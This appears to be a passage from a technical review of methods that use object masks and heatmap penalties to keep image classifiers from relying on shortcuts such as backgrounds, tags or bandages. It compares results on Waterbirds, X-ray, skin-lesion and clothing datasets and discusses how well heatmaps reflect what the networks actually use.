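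Their test for shortcuts used Waterbirds-100, an artificial collection in which every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. The researchers also reversed the task, asking the network to name the background and using the area outside the box as the mask. They used B-cos networks, with boxes for 1% of the training images. The worst group is waterbirds on land.

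| Training | Naming the bird, worst group | Naming the bird, all images | Naming the background, worst group | Naming the background, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Energy | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| L1 | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |

Changing only the heatmap could not have produced these gains. The training images and correct answers were the same in both tasks, so the network could learn whether to use the bird or the background only from the boxes. But 56.1% is not much better than guessing between two answers, so the guided network probably still relied heavily on the background, even if its heatmaps looked good.

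### Training without hand-drawn masks

In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) use no human-made masks. Their network learns from class labels alone to switch off parts of its own feature maps before it classifies the image. For the bird datasets with misleading backgrounds, they add a penalty that gradually reduces the active area to 25% or 35%. They expect a network that can keep only a few regions to keep the ones that generalise best.

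The next table gives results for a ConvNeXt network. In Waterbirds-95, 5% of the training birds appear on the "wrong" background. The two versions of AIM go back to different depths in the network, and both keep about 35% of the area active. The last column gives the share of the Grad-CAM map that falls on the bird.

| Collection | Network | Worst-group accuracy | Share on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
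| Waterbirds-100 | Ordinary | 39.6% | 57.2% |
| Waterbirds-100 | AIM, more layers | 77.1% | 57.2% |
| Waterbirds-100 | AIM, fewer layers | 78.1% | 68.5% |
| Waterbirds-95 | Ordinary | 81.6% | 68.3% |
| Waterbirds-95 | AIM, more layers | 90.7% | 63.0% |
| Waterbirds-95 | AIM, fewer layers | 92.3% | 71.7% |

On Waterbirds-100, one version's accuracy on the worst group nearly doubled although its share didn't change. On Waterbirds-95, the same version became more accurate while its share fell. Judging these networks by overlap alone would have missed the improvement. It isn't obvious why AIM works so well on Waterbirds-100, where the background predicts the training labels perfectly, so the labels give the network no reason to use the bird instead. It may have helped that the network had already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, and a small active area may suit a compact bird better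 than a spread-out landscape.

*From Attribution to Action* describes ALIGN, which trains a second network, the masker, to draw the masks. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) alternate between two steps. The masker first looks for a mask M that makes this difference as close to 1 as possible:

d = f(x inside M) − f(x outside M)

Here f is the classifier's probability for the correct class. Other terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then trains on the labels, with a penalty for any mismatch between its Grad-CAM map and the mask.

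This has a weakness, because the masker learns from the classifier what counts as evidence. If the classifier relies on water, a mask of the water makes d large, and the next step would then train the classifier's heatmap to highlight this shortcut.

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on four photograph collections with the same five classes, training on one and testing on each of the others. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of the 12 pairs, but less accurate than ordinary training in the other 4. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. The collections differ in many ways, so a gain here is weaker evidence of better reasons than a gain on images where only the shortcut has changed.

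The quality of the masks mattered. For all four collections, when masks from a general segmentation program replaced the learned ones, accuracy on test images from the training collection was lower than with no heatmap penalty.

### A vision-language model as the annotator

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, let a vision-language model do the marking. An expert only has to describe each class in words. The procedure then runs as follows:

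1. Choose the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since shortcuts tend to make it confident.
2. Compute a heatmap for each one and group its positive values into a few clusters.
3. Show the vision-language model the image, the clusters and the expert's description, and ask which clusters are irrelevant.
4. Fine-tune the classifier with Ross and colleagues' penalty on those clusters.

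One test used knee X-rays to which the researchers had added hospital tags. In training, 50% of the healthy knees but 2.5% of the arthritic ones had a tag. In the test set, tags were equally common in both classes. With GPT-4o as the annotator, which judged 87% of the clusters correctly, worst-group accuracy rose by 16 percentage points and overall accuracy didn't fall. With GPT-5, which judged all the clusters correctly, worst-group accuracy rose by 20 points. Both models are now old, so the quality of the judgements should be less of an obstacle today.

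The method also improved performance on the worst group in a collection of skin lesion images, where coloured bandages were common next to benign lesions and rare next to malignant ones. In these images, the model rejected nearly everything except the lesion. That can remove shortcuts nobody has noticed, but it may also discourage the classifier from using the skin around a lesion, which the dermatologist in Boggust and colleagues' study thought might be informative.

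Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a background in data science to compare heatmaps from before and after the correction, and these participants preferred the later ones in 86% of cases. This shows that the heatmaps became more plausible. The evidence about the classifier's reasons comes from the test sets in which tags and bandages no longer predicted the class.

### Better overlap and better deletion scores

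Most work on heatmap penalties measures overlap and accuracy. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) also ran deletion and insertion tests. Their penalty is λ × (β − α), where α is the average Grad-CAM value inside the mask and β is the average outside it. They compared it with a penalty that uses rough reference regions from CLIP.

Across six networks and three collections (breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers), the average IoU ranged from 34% to 81% with CAMAL and from 2% to 13% with the CLIP regions. The deletion average was 39% lower and the insertion average 35% higher, both improvements. But accuracy was about the same, with CAMAL ahead in half of the 18 comparisons. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit may be better attention rather than better performance.

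The CAMAL networks' confidence fell quickly when the deletion test removed the highlighted pixels, which shows that the object matters to them. The result doesn't show that the object matters more to them than to the other networks. The other networks' heatmaps often highlighted the background, so the test removed different pixels from their images first. Hiding the annotated object from both kinds of network would be a fairer comparison. Testing them on images with misleading backgrounds would also help.

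### Changing the heatmap or changing the images

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared the two approaches directly. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in up to 95% of the training images and was assigned at random in the main test.

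Two of their training objectives act on the gradient heatmap. One penalises values outside the clothing, and the other pushes the whole map towards the mask. A third objective uses the same masks without heatmaps, training the network on extra copies of the images in which only the clothing is visible.

| Use of the masks | Largest average gain in the heatmap's share on the clothing | Largest average gain in accuracy with a random shortcut |
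|---|---|---|
| Heatmap penalties | 14 points | 1.6 points |
| Images with only the clothing visible | Smaller | 4.8 points |

These accuracy gains are optimistic for both approaches, because the researchers chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on the test with random shortcuts. Even so, the heatmap penalties did little for accuracy. They raised the share clearly for plain gradients and closely related methods, but much less for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which don't use the gradients that the penalties acted on.

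Dembinsky and colleagues also tested each network on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut:

preference = (accuracy with only the clothing) − (accuracy with only the shortcut)

A network that scores 60% on the clothing and 90% on the shortcut has a preference of −30 points. Training on images of the clothing alone raised this number most reliably for corner squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label. The heatmap penalties had smaller and less consistent effects.

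Rao and colleagues' different result, a gain of almost 13 points on the worst group, may be partly due to their network, although the two studies also differ in their images and penalties. This explanation fits Ross and colleagues' condition. The heatmap of a B-cos network follows its computation closely, so a penalty on the heatmap is more likely to change the computation. With plain gradients in an ordinary network, the heatmap can more easily change without a matching change in the computation.

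The tint was the hardest shortcut to correct because it covers the clothing as well as the background, so no mask can separate it from the required features. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had already suspected that poor generalisation isn't always caused by something in a particular part of the image. Training with masks helped their networks when the test images differed from the training images, but the networks whose heatmaps improved most did not reliably generalise best.

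The heatmaps also didn't become more faithful when the classifier used better reasons. For backgrounds that agreed with the label 95% of the time, training on the clothing alone improved accuracy and preference, but a removal-based faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods. The same score fell in a network trained with all the objectives together to ignore the corner square, even though that network was more accurate when the square was random, relied more on the clothing and had heatmaps that highlighted the clothing more. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that its heatmaps had shifted towards the clothing more than its decisions had. The original network's heatmaps could score well by highlighting the square, because that network used the square.
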